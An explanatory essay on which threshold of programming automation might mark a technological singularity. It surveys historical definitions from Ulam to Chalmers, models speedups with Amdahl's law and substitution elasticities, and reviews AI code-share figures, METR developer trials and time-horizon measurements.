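# What threshold of automation of programming would mark a technological singularity

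## What "singularity" has meant, and what programming includes

The technological singularity is a hypothetical future transition in which technology, usually artificial intelligence (AI), changes so quickly or so deeply that past experience stops being a useful guide. Some writers use the term for the arrival of machines more intelligent than any person, others for a runaway process in which such machines build still better ones, and others for a period of extremely fast change. Programming is relevant because AI systems are software, so software that could produce software without human help might also improve itself. Some people therefore place the singularity at the point where software development needs no human developers, or where nobody has to tell a computer what to do. Whether either event counts as a singularity depends on which meaning of the term is used, and on whether "programming"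 means writing out instructions or all the work of getting a machine to do something useful.

### The meanings in order of appearance

The oldest use of "singularity" in this sense is in Stanislaw Ulam's obituary of the mathematician John von Neumann, published in 1958. Ulam recalled a conversation with him about the ever accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could no longer go on in its familiar form. Ulam's account of the conversation is one sentence long and mentions neither computers nor intelligence. In his own essay *Can We Survive Technology?*, von Neumann worried instead that industrial growth had depended since the eighteenth century on ever more geographical and political room, and that this room had run out.

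*AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, traces the idea of a machine-driven runaway to Alan Turing, who thought in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers, and to the statistician I. J. Good, who described the mechanism in 1959. The classic statement, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines. Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, which is too strong for the premises, since each improvement might be harder to find than the last. He thought it more probable than not that people would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, and that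 it would be the last invention they need make, provided it was docile enough to explain how to control it. He gave no timetable for the explosion. Current writers usually use "intelligence explosion" to mean an AI-driven acceleration that squeezes years of AI progress into months or less.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, used the word "singularity" for the transition to greater-than-human intelligence. In a 1983 magazine piece, quoted in Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, he compared this transition to the centre of a black hole because nobody could see past it. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030, which is about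 four years from now. He described four possible routes: AI, computer networks that "wake up", interfaces intimate enough to make their users superhuman, and biological improvements to the human brain.

In his 1993 essay, Vinge called superhumanity "the essence of the Singularity" and expected that without it there would be only a glut of technical riches that nobody properly absorbed. By that definition, machines that did all the world's programming at the level of a competent human would produce only that glut. He also listed the automation of higher and higher level jobs among the symptoms of an approaching singularity, and the loss of programming jobs would be one such symptom.

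In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil argued that each generation of technology helps to make the next, so technology improves at least exponentially. He estimated that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, and that the twenty-first century will contain about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. He called the Singularity a "rupture in the fabric of human history", but he also said that growth rates stay mathematically finite and that the rupture exists only from the currently limited viewpoint of humans, who will become vastly smarter by merging with their machines. A later article, *Reinventing humanity*, describes the Singularity as a future period rather than a moment. Kurzweil's version is therefore the hardest of the historical ones to identify with a specific event.

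The word has since taken on both weaker and stronger meanings. Transpolitica complains that the training organisation Singularity University uses it for any rapid disruption of a business, such as digital photography displacing film. The philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of the idea, describes a stronger sense, in which a singularity is a fundamental discontinuity in human history, after which our fate depends largely on how we interact with artificial agents. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, reserves the word for its mathematical sense, in which a quantity grows past every finite level before a fixed date.

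### Three schools

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) made the best-known attempt to sort these meanings. He found three schools of thought, each with a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Main advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming | Change follows smooth curves, so forecasters can say fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive | Kurzweil, John Smart |
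| Event horizon | Minds that improve on human intelligence will make a future different in kind from the past | Only an equally intelligent mind could predict what such minds will do, so the future beyond them is absolutely unpredictable | Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Intelligence produces technology, so technology that improves intelligence closes a feedback loop | Each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, and intelligence surges until it meets physical limits | Good, Yudkowsky |

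The three schools' core claims support one another, but their strong claims conflict. Suppose a forecaster extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. The event horizon school must object that nobody can forecast past that arrival, and the intelligence explosion school must object that progress would run far faster than the old curve once minds at transistor speed were doing the research. So a person who says that automated programming will bring "the singularity" cannot mean all three strong claims.

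Yudkowsky credits Vinge with coining the word and treats the event horizon as its original meaning. Ulam's sentence is a quarter of a century older and doesn't fit neatly into any of the schools, because it describes acceleration as causing a break in human affairs. The strong event horizon claim also rules out less prediction than it seems to. Yudkowsky illustrates it with the chess computer Deep Blue, whose moves only an equally good player could foresee, but a weak player can still predict that Deep Blue will win.

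### Chalmers's version of the argument

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, a philosopher's attempt to put Good's reasoning into a form that opponents could attack step by step, picks out the intelligence explosion as the core sense of the word. He sets aside a loose sense (rapid change with unpredictable consequences) and a strict one (speed and intelligence going to infinity). His argument has three premises:

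1. Before long there will be AI, by which he means a system at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. Soon after that there will be AI+, a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
3. Soon after AI+ there will be AI++, or superintelligence, as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

It follows that superintelligence will exist before too long. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the conclusion is much weaker than most popular forecasts. Every step also carries the condition "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, a ban or lack of interest.

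Chalmers supports the first premise mainly by arguing that the brain is a machine which people will eventually be able to simulate. He supports the second by observing that most methods of making software can be improved, so a method good enough for AI should soon yield something better. Good's explosion depends on the third premise, which rests on what Chalmers, in a later reply to his critics also titled *The Singularity*, calls a proportionality thesis: more intelligence brings proportionately more ability to design intelligent systems. This is the weakest part of the argument, because if a 10% gain in intelligence allowed only a 5% gain in the next generation and 2.5% in the one after, intelligence would level off. The computer scientist Drew McDermott raised almost exactly this objection. Chalmers answered that the argument by definition counts only steps of at least a fixed size, but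 he conceded that one may still doubt whether each system could manage such a step. That concession matters more than the formal reply, because whether the steps shrink is an empirical question. By Chalmers's count, about four of the 26 commentaries on his article treated a singularity as likely, eleven or so were sympathetic, three were mildly sceptical and seven were wholly sceptical.

A variant of the argument that is more useful here does not need a single measure of intelligence. It requires only a capacity that amplifies itself, meaning that a system with more of it can build systems with still more, and a link from that capacity to abilities people care about. A machine could therefore start the process while still being worse than humans at most things. A system that surpassed all humans at programming but at nothing else would fall short of Good's ultraintelligent machine and of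 AI+, but it might still set off an explosion if programming skill were enough to produce systems with more programming skill. If progress also depends on experiments, computing power or judgement about which ideas to try, better programming alone would not be enough.

### Software in the idea

Good's argument contains the basis for the programming threshold. Its second premise is that designing machines is an intellectual activity, and much of the design of a modern AI system is software. In his summary of the paper, Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later ones. In his account, the machine is generally superior first, and its design work follows from that. People who place the singularity at automated programming reverse this order, starting from one intellectual activity and hoping that the rest will follow.

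Vinge worried about software more than most. In 1993 he expected the software for a mind to be a tricky process with many false starts, likely to lag behind the hardware. He also wrote that the singularity might never happen, because hardware progress would level off if people could not automate the increasingly complex design work behind it. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) still thought the singularity was the most likely outcome short of catastrophe, but said a plausible explanation for failure would be that "we never figure out how to 'do the software'". The first possible symptom he listed was that software creation "continues as the province of software engineering". Software projects would then fail ever more spectacularly, demand would fall for chips that no one could use properly, and Moore's law would eventually stall with no physical barrier in sight.

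The first symptom in the notes does not imply that the end of software engineering would be the singularity. If engineers' continued hold on software is a sign of failure, its end is evidence only that this particular failure is not occurring, not that superhuman minds have arrived. Also, "the software" here means the program for a mind (Vinge's alternative phrase was to find the soul in the hardware), not programs in general. Chalmers used the word in the same way when he named software as the biggest bottleneck on the path to AI, meaning that nobody had found the right algorithms. A machine could write unlimited quantities of correct code without finding those algorithms.

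An earlier talk by Vinge, *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* (Vinge, 2005), comes closest to naming the programming threshold outright. It listed "the end of software engineering" under software near the singularity, with a separate heading for what comes after. Vinge still expected some engineering to continue, with projects splitting into three kinds. Mathematicians can prove some programs correct. Others suit step-by-step engineering, where "we can at least fool ourselves" that the specification is well defined. The last kind, which he called Mongo Projects, consists of very large things that people badly want but can describe only vaguely, though they are sure they will recognise success. The kinds differ mainly in how well anyone can say what the program should do, rather than in how hard the code is to write.

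### What programming includes

Ulam's obituary of von Neumann also contains an early use of the word "coder." Ulam wrote that von Neumann's wife, Klára, became one of the first coders of mathematical problems for electronic computers. His wording separates the problem from the coding, and that division still holds in commercial software, where coding is one of about seven tasks.

Suppose a hospital wants a scheduling program so that its operating rooms stand idle less often. Someone must first find out what the hospital wants, which is hard because the administrators would like every room full and the surgeons would like one kept free for emergencies. Someone must then write a specification, which states what the program must do but not how: no surgeon in two rooms at once, one room always free, and as few idle hours as those rules allow. The next step is to design the program by choosing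 its main parts, its method for searching through possible schedules, and what happens when the network fails. Writing code, in the narrow sense of instructions that a computer can carry out, comes only after these steps.

Testing checks the code against the specification. A careful team also checks that the specification fits the hospital's needs, since a program can meet every written requirement and still be useless. Deployment puts the program into daily use, which includes transferring real bookings and training staff. Maintenance lasts as long as the program does, because the hospital may open a new wing, the rules on working hours may change, or someone may discover a security flaw in a third-party component. These tasks overlap and repeat. Surgeons often discover what they wanted only after trying the first version, and the team then has to start again from the beginning.

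"Automated programming" can therefore mean different things. In the narrowest sense, a machine writes code from a human's design. In a wider sense, it takes a specification and handles everything from design to maintenance. In the widest sense, it also works out what the hospital wants, and perhaps notices the idle rooms before anyone complains. Much disagreement about how close programming is to full automation comes from people using the term in different senses.

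A second ambiguity is whether the threshold refers to work that is automatable or work that is automated. A task is automatable when an available system could do it well enough at a tolerable cost, and automated when machines do it instead of people. This follows Chalmers's distinction between having a capacity and using it. His two kinds of defeater, which keep a capacity from being used, also apply to programming. Some are motivational. A bank may not trust a machine with its payment system, or a regulator may require a named engineer to approve each change. Others are situational, such as a shortage of computing power. Chalmers admits that the line between lacking a capacity and being unable to use it blurs when resources are scarce, and this is true of programming too. If a system could replace a programming team only at a hundred times the team's cost, one could say either that it has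 the ability but lacks the resources, or that it lacks the ability in any sense that matters. Programming may become automatable years before it is automated. The later date matters for an intelligence explosion, because a feedback loop in AI development depends on machines actually doing the work.

### Four tests for a threshold

A threshold is useful if people can observe and date it, if it stays fixed as technology improves, and if crossing it has important consequences. The historical definitions vary in how well they meet these criteria.

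A threshold that depends on general superiority is hard to observe. Confirming that a machine surpasses every human in every intellectual activity would require comparing them across all such activities, and Vinge thought that the triggering event might surprise even the researchers involved. Thresholds in programming are easier to observe, since a company can check whether any person wrote or reviewed the code in its latest release.

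A singularity defined as accelerating change is hard to date. Suppose that progress grows exponentially, in proportion to e^(kt), where t is time and k is a constant. Moving s years along the curve multiplies every value by the same factor, e^(ks), and leaves the shape unchanged. Observers in any year see slower progress behind them and faster progress ahead, so no date on the curve is special. Kurzweil claims that the growth rate itself rises exponentially. That would make later years differ from earlier ones, but the curve would still have no abrupt change to mark a singularity. Anyone who wants a date has to choose a rate of progress and use the date when the curve reaches it.

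The third test is whether a definition depends on what people can currently understand or do. Kurzweil's break in history is a break only for unenhanced minds, and it would recede as minds improved. The meaning of "programming" has shifted in a similar way. Early programmers wrote machine instructions by hand. When compilers, which translate a more readable language into those instructions, took over that work, people kept using "programming" for what remained. If the word always means the part that machines cannot yet do, programming can never be fully automated. A definition can avoid this problem by fixing the list of tasks and the standard of performance in advance, for example as the work that human software teams did in a stated year.

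The last test comes from Yudkowsky's objection to bare definitions. An old FAQ from the Extropians, a group of technology enthusiasts, defined the Singularity as the time when technological development will be fastest. Yudkowsky asked what made that moment interesting apart from the definition, and what followed from it. The tests can conflict, because the events that are easiest to observe and date, such as the last line of code a person writes at some company, may change very little. Anyone who says that the singularity arrives with automated programming therefore has to say what automated programming would cause, and by what steps.

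## Automating the writing of code

Inventors have automated programming before, by the standards of their day. In the 1940s programmers punched their instructions into paper tape as patterns of holes. In a paper from that decade, Saul Gorn of the Aberdeen Proving Ground concluded that automatic programming was feasible. He meant what programmers now call an assembler, which let a person type a short code such as CLA and have the machine punch the right holes. People later used the phrase for compilers for languages such as Fortran. The computer scientist David Parnas told this history in 1985, while arguing that nobody could write trustworthy software for a planned American missile shield. He concluded that "automatic programming" had always been a euphemism for programming in a higher-level language than was then available to programmers.

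Rich and Waters (1992), in *Approaches to Automatic Programming*, also call automatic programming a moving target, though they think the name suited assemblers and compilers when these were new. They rate Fortran, which let many scientists use a computer without hiring a programmer, as arguably a greater step than anything that followed. Balzer (1973), in *A Global View of Automatic Programming*, defined the term broadly, as using a computing system to make effective use of that or another system for a user's task, and conceded that this definition barely excluded compilers, operating systems or text editors.

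### Whether the threshold always recedes

Rich and Waters opened their 1988 article on the myths of automatic programming with what they called the "cocktail party" description, which Aalto University's course notes *Automated Software Engineering* quote at length. In this description, there would be no more programming. An end user who knew only about, say, accounting would write a brief requirement, and a system that knew only about programming would turn it into an efficient program.

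Rich and Waters thought almost every part of this was wrong. A brief request makes sense only to a listener who knows the subject, so the system would have to be an expert in accounting and every other field. Requirements are also never complete. A complete set for a cash machine would have to cover every screen layout, every possible fault on the line to the bank and what to do if someone tampers with a card. Users, like the surgeons in the hospital example, also find out what they want by trying early versions. Whatever users typed into the new system would still need careful writing, debugging and upkeep, as large spreadsheets do, so the users would have become programmers.

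Over this history, the name came to describe different work, and the work it had once described mostly disappeared. Hardly anyone now translates a business program into machine instructions by hand. The change of name therefore doesn't show that the threshold will always recede. Someone who had defined the threshold in 1950 as "machines turn written formulas into machine code" could have dated its crossing to within a few years.

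Some of the reasons Parnas and Rich and Waters gave for expecting no further leap also no longer hold. Parnas argued that if the input to an automatic system describes an algorithm, then writing the input is programming, and that if it doesn't, the program will usually be woefully inefficient. The second claim is no longer true. Engineers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, now give Claude underspecified problems, stating the goal and leaving the method to the model. In 1992, Rich and Waters saw no hint that AI was near expertise in every field, and thought it was far from being able to converse in ordinary language. Current models have largely removed both obstacles. The remaining objections, that requirements are incomplete and users change their minds, concern what a program should do. They don't show that people must keep writing the code, so machines could still come to write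 all of it from a human's description.

### How much code AI writes

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code merged into the company's shared codebase before February 2025. That month, Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code, a tool that lets the model edit files and run programs itself. By May 2026, Claude's share of merged code was over 80%. Many of the staff think Claude's code was still worse than human code in late 2025 but roughly as good by spring 2026.

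Anthropic's engineers also merged more code. Lines merged per engineer per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, began to climb in 2025 when Claude could run code instead of only suggesting it, and climbed faster in 2026 as the models worked alone for longer. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain" because counting lines measures quantity over quality. In a March 2026 poll of 130 employees on its research teams, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much as they would have without AI, and Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

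Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, gave the company's latest figure in *Cloud Next ‘26* (2026), putting the share of new code that AI generates and engineers approve at 75% in April, up from 50% the previous autumn. It was 25% in 2024, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026). By October, according to Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes'*, Pichai no longer treated the percentage as a meaningful measure. He pointed instead to the first four weeks of Argon, Google's internal coding agent, when engineers submitted 30% more changes and had to reverse about a third fewer.

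Pichai had good reason to drop the percentage, because it depends heavily on what counts as code. Anthropic's leaders have put Claude's share at 90% or more by including scripts and experiments. The 80% figure covers only production code that the company can trace to Claude, and the remaining 20% includes automatically generated files that no human typed either. If code includes the instructions that processors run, the machine-written share was close to 100% decades ago, because compilers produce nearly all of them.

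A high share is also a poor measure of how much human work AI has replaced. Suppose an engineer writes 100 lines a day, and an AI system adds 400 lines that nobody would otherwise have written. The AI share is then 80%, though the engineer types as much as before. Anthropic's figures alone don't rule this out. If output per engineer is eight times its 2024 level and Claude wrote 80% of it, the other 20% is still 1.6 times what an engineer produced in 2024. Engineers almost certainly type far less than that (one employee reported having written no code for about five months), but the share doesn't show this.

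The additional code varies widely in value. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand. The supervising engineer thought the work would have taken a person four years. But Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, says that his colleagues now generate plenty of barely useful code, such as a tool for drawing the dependencies between a project's tasks. Rich and Waters predicted a similar outcome in 1992, that people would use most of the gains from automatic programming to build bigger systems.

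An engineer has approved every line in Google's 75%, so that figure could reach 100% with a person still responsible for each change. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) argues that no single metric perfectly tracks the automation of AI research and development, and recommends using several together, including how researchers divide their time and how much of the budget goes to capital. Time use is the more useful of these here, because the effect of faster coding on the whole job depends on how much of the job was coding.

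### What faster coding does to the whole job

Let a job take one unit of time, and let coding take a fraction p of it. If AI makes coding s times faster, the coding takes p/s, everything else still takes 1 − p, and the whole job takes (1 − p) + p/s. Dividing the old time by the new one gives

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Under Amdahl's law, the parts of a project that don't get faster limit how much the whole project can speed up. If coding takes 40 days of a 100-day project, making it ten times faster cuts those 40 days to 4 and the project to 64, a speedup of about 1.56 times. If coding took no time at all, the project would still take 60 days, a speedup of about 1.67 times.

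| Coding's share of the work | Speedup if coding is ten times faster | Speedup if coding takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.56 | 1.67 |
| 60% | 2.17 | 2.50 |
| 80% | 3.57 | 5.00 |
| 95% | 6.90 | 20.00 |

In the 40% case, going from tenfold faster coding to instant coding saves only four more days. The last step to full automation would therefore barely change the team's schedule, because most of the savings would already have come from the earlier speedup.

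A singularity in the sense of an intelligence explosion would need a speedup far larger than 1.67, which shortens a year's work to a little over seven months. Automating coding alone could shorten it to one month only if coding made up about 92% of the work. The speedup also happens only once, whereas Good's explosion requires each gain to lead to further gains. That could happen only if the faster work led to AI systems that sped up the other tasks as well.

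Some jobs consist almost entirely of coding, and the gains on these are large. Google says that agents and engineers together completed a complex code migration six times faster than engineers alone could have a year earlier. In *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) told investors that a team working on Chrome was on track to finish two years of refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does) in three months. In both cases the existing program determines most of what the new code must do. Amdahl's law predicts speedups like these when p is close to 1, and they are a poor guide to projects that start with only a vague idea of what to build.

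A weakness of Amdahl's law is that it assumes every project needs the same amount of code and the same amount of other work. Under that assumption, code output could grow only as fast as research, and neither could grow by more than a factor of 1/(1 − p), where p is the share of researchers' time spent on coding. With half their time on coding, neither could more than double, however fast coding became. Anthropic's code output rose eightfold, so people there must now be using more code for each unit of other work.

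Kwa works out what the eightfold rise implies once researchers can vary the recipe. The assumptions and conclusion are his own opinion, and others at METR disagree. In his simplest model, a researcher's output is

output = (code)^β × (other work)^(1−β)

where β is the share of time that coding took before AI. If code grows by a factor M and other work stays the same, output grows by M^β. Kwa sets β at 0.5, roughly the median of what the people he asked found reasonable, so an eightfold rise in code means 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times as much output. With β at 0.4 the answer would be 2.3.

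A more general model adds the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily extra code can make up for a shortage of other work. If AI makes an hour of coding g times more productive, and researchers divide their time as well as possible, output grows by

U = [β g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

When σ is zero, extra code adds nothing to output without more of everything else, and the formula becomes Amdahl's law. For values of σ between 0.5 and 2, Kwa finds that the observed rise in code implies an output gain of 2.75 to 2.91, so his estimate for the present barely depends on σ.

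The effect of fully automating code depends heavily on σ. With coding at 40% of the work and g growing without limit, the formula gives a ceiling of 1.67 when σ is 0, about 2.8 when σ is 0.5, and no ceiling when σ is 1 or more. Taken literally, having no ceiling would mean that enough code could replace all thought about what to build and all checking of the results, which is hard to believe. Extra code probably becomes a worse substitute for other work as it becomes more plentiful, and the effect of a thousandfold rise can't be inferred from that of an eightfold rise. The case for a dramatic effect from automated coding alone therefore depends on what happens at levels of code output that nobody has observed.

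Even the present figure of 2.8 is probably too high. AI is likely to speed up routine code more than critical code, and Kwa gets gains of 2.33 to 2.66 under a range of assumptions about this difference. AI-written code may also be wordier. In METR's 2025 trial, developers who could use AI wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per completed task. If a middle value of 1.83 applied at Anthropic, the eightfold rise would shrink to about 4.4-fold and the output gain to roughly 2. Researchers may also write code because doing so with AI is fun. However, Kwa assumes that AI gives no help with tasks other than coding, which is surely too pessimistic. His central estimate is that coding agents multiply researchers' output by about 2.5, but AI progress also depends on computing power.

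As Anthropic produced more code, human review of that code became a new bottleneck, which the company describes as a sign of Amdahl's law. Automated review eases this bottleneck somewhat. In a retrospective test, Anthropic found that a Claude reviewer checking every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. But if people must still read every change, their reading speed limits how much code the company can safely use.

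### METR's trials

Estimating a speedup from lines of code requires many assumptions. A more direct method is to time people working with and without AI. METR did this between February and June 2025 in a randomised trial with experienced developers who help maintain open-source software, which anyone can use and modify. The developers worked on their own projects and described each task in advance. METR then randomly assigned each task to either allow or prohibit AI, and the developers recorded how long it took. Because the assignment was random, harder tasks were no more likely to end up in one group than the other.

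Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, a mistake Kwa attributes partly to their inexperience with the tools.

The slowdown result is out of date because it applies to the models of early 2025, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could complete tasks that take a skilled person about an hour and a half. A model released a year later could complete tasks that take about twelve hours. The gap between felt and measured speed still matters because companies continue to rely on their employees' impressions. Anthropic cites METR's research on this gap as one reason to discount the fourfold gain its own staff reported.

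METR (2026) describes a second trial, begun in August 2025 with newer tools. It had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and covered more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. With AI, tasks took 18% less time among the returning developers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less among the new recruits (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals are consistent with no effect, but the central estimate for the returning developers had changed from a clear slowdown to a speedup of similar size.

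METR considers these numbers unreliable and probably too low, because developers had become less willing to work without AI. More of them refused to join a study that would make them do half of their work without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some too. Between 30% and 50% of those who did join said they held back some tasks that they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours without it. Another completed none of the tasks for which METR had ruled out AI. Tasks had also become difficult to time, since developers often worked on something else while an agent ran. The missing tasks were mostly those on which people expected AI to help most, so the true speedup was probably larger, by an unknown amount. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) treats the new data as a sign that recent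 models speed developers up materially.

Any such trial needs people who are willing to work without AI, and they become scarcer as coding comes closer to full automation. METR is considering several other designs, each with drawbacks. Assigning each developer to work either with or without AI on all tasks would stop them from withholding particular tasks, but it would make recruitment even more selective. Giving everyone the same fixed tasks would also prevent withholding, but it would lose the first trial's main novelty, that developers chose real tasks from their own projects. Shorter experiments with higher pay might persuade more people to work without AI for a while.

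## Automating the whole job of a software engineer

Coding is only part of an engineer's work, so some people put the decisive threshold at the whole job. An AI crosses it when it can take a project from a vague request to working, maintained software as well and as cheaply as a good engineer would, with no engineer supervising. For example, a hospital administrator could mention that operating rooms sit idle, and the system would do everything else, from questioning the surgeons to repairing the scheduling program years later. The administrator still supplies the goal, so deciding what to build is a separate question. The threshold also differs from the "automated coder" in AI forecasting, which has to replace the coding staff of a leading AI project, whereas most engineers work for ordinary customers.

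It is hard to tell whether an AI still needs supervision, since a company may keep engineers on out of caution. One possible test comes from chess, where for some years a person and a program playing together could beat the program alone, until programs became so strong that the person added nothing. A software company could likewise compare projects that an engineer reviews with projects that no one with technical skills looks at. The AI would pass once the review no longer improved the software enough to justify its cost.

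The same AI model can be cheaper than an engineer on a small job and more expensive on a large one. METR has proposed measuring this crossover with an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI and a person get the same improvement for the same money. Below that budget, the AI achieves more for the money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a first trial on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that each 1% of extra speed costs about $2,500 in human labour. Six AI models, each allowed up to $10,000 a run, had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. The contest is a harsh test because volunteers had already made the training over 30 times faster, leaving few easy gains. Stronger models have also come out since the trial.

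### The argument that programming is the last technical job

In an online discussion about careers, one software engineer imagined being replaced by an AI working with a nontechnical person who knew the business. In that case, the engineer wrote, "I expect something resembling a singularity within 5 years." The engineer thought AI would either fail to automate software engineers for a while or "automate every career quite soon after software engineering". In another discussion, a veteran programmer expected low-end programming jobs to change radically, but thought that people who could solve customers' problems would be needed "until the actual singularity (when NOBODY is needed)".

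According to the veteran, many senior engineers spend less than 20% of their time on code. They spend much of the rest learning what customers need, finding out why a live system has failed and anticipating unusual cases. An AI that did all of this unsupervised would have to question people, plan over months and notice its own mistakes. The argument is that most office jobs require the same abilities, so an AI that could replace the engineer could probably replace the accountant and the marketing manager too.

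Engineers also automate other people's work, which the first forum writer estimated at perhaps 30% of the job. People still do many clerical tasks only because nobody has found it worthwhile to pay a software team to automate them. If an AI could do that team's work for a few dollars, it would become worthwhile to automate many of them, even tasks that the AI could not do well directly.

Neither point is enough for a singularity. An AI that did every office job as well as a competent person would transform the economy, but Vinge's definition requires greater-than-human intelligence, and an intelligence explosion requires AI progress itself to accelerate. To reach a singularity, the argument needs the further claim that AI research is also office work, done mostly in software, so machines would soon take it over and build better machines. The forecast's five years presumably leave time for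 that.

### Why software might come early

Programming is unusually easy to train AI models to do. A developer who wants a model to fix bugs can collect thousands of past bugs from public projects, let the model attempt each one many times, run the project's tests on every attempt, and adjust the model to make successful attempts more likely. This is reinforcement learning, and a round of feedback can take only minutes. Nobody can train a model to run a hiring department this way, because it may take a year to learn whether a new employee was a good choice, and managers may disagree even then.

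*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives similar reasons why companies may automate AI research before most other work. AI research is mainly digital and has many clear measures of success, and AI companies have unmatched data on how they do it. Progress in biology, by contrast, may have to rely on slower, noisier or more expensive feedback from the physical world. Another reason is that AI laboratories focus disproportionately on coding, as the forum post *METR Time Horizons* notes. On this view, automated software engineering would be like Deep Blue's victory at chess, a great achievement but little evidence that AI can do other work.

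The reply is convincing for writing code to a specification, but weaker for the whole job. Tests cannot show whether a model has understood the surgeons, or whether its design will still be easy to change in three years. These parts of engineering lack quick feedback for the same reasons that hiring does. So the more of the job the threshold includes, the stronger the "last job" argument and the later the threshold is likely to arrive.

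The two views make different predictions about other work. If engineering needs general intelligence, models should improve at law or design about as fast as they improve at software, and the best model for software should usually be the best at other work too. If software is a special case, models' progress at other work should fall further behind, especially where nobody can check the results quickly. Progress at other work could also trail software by a steady amount, which would make each view partly right.

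### Time horizons

The best-known measure of progress towards automating an engineer's job is the time horizon, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. It measures the difficulty of the tasks rather than how long the model works on them. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

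METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the estimate. METR pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. A model then makes six separate attempts at each task. METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the results, which one can write as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

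where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and b measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists the time horizons of leading models up to February 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the newest time horizon, from METR's November update.

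| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a work week |

METR first estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Growth since 2024 has been about twice as fast, and the November update puts the doubling time at roughly 3.6 months, or a tenfold rise each year. Going from a 40-hour week to a 2,000-hour working year takes between five and six doublings, so if the trend held, models would reach year-long tasks around the middle of 2028.

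The AI critic Gary Marcus objects that a 50% chance of success is a low standard for an engineer. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he also points out that an engineer's real job may be to oversee projects lasting months or years. The curve shows how much the first objection matters. Claude Mythos Preview, a model from spring 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 16 hours and an 80% horizon of about 4 hours, which corresponds to b = 1. With the same b, a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would succeed 80% of the time on 10-hour tasks, 95% of the time on two-hour tasks, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about 24 minutes.

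Retrying a task helps only to a limited extent. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its time horizon, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. More attempts could have helped with only some of the rest, and only if someone could tell which attempts had succeeded.

The long end of the scale is also poorly measured. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, it had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the times for the rest. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so its 12-hour figure came with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. By May, METR warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), the November update, added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, but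 the human times for the longest are again estimates.

For the whole-job threshold, the content of the tasks matters more than their length. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists differences between METR's tasks and real work that METR itself acknowledges. In the original set, every task had clear instructions and could be scored by a computer, and none involved working with or against anyone else. Few limited the resources a model could use, and very few had penalties for mistakes. The tasks therefore left out vague requests, colleagues and years of maintenance, which make up most of the difference between an engineer's job and coding.

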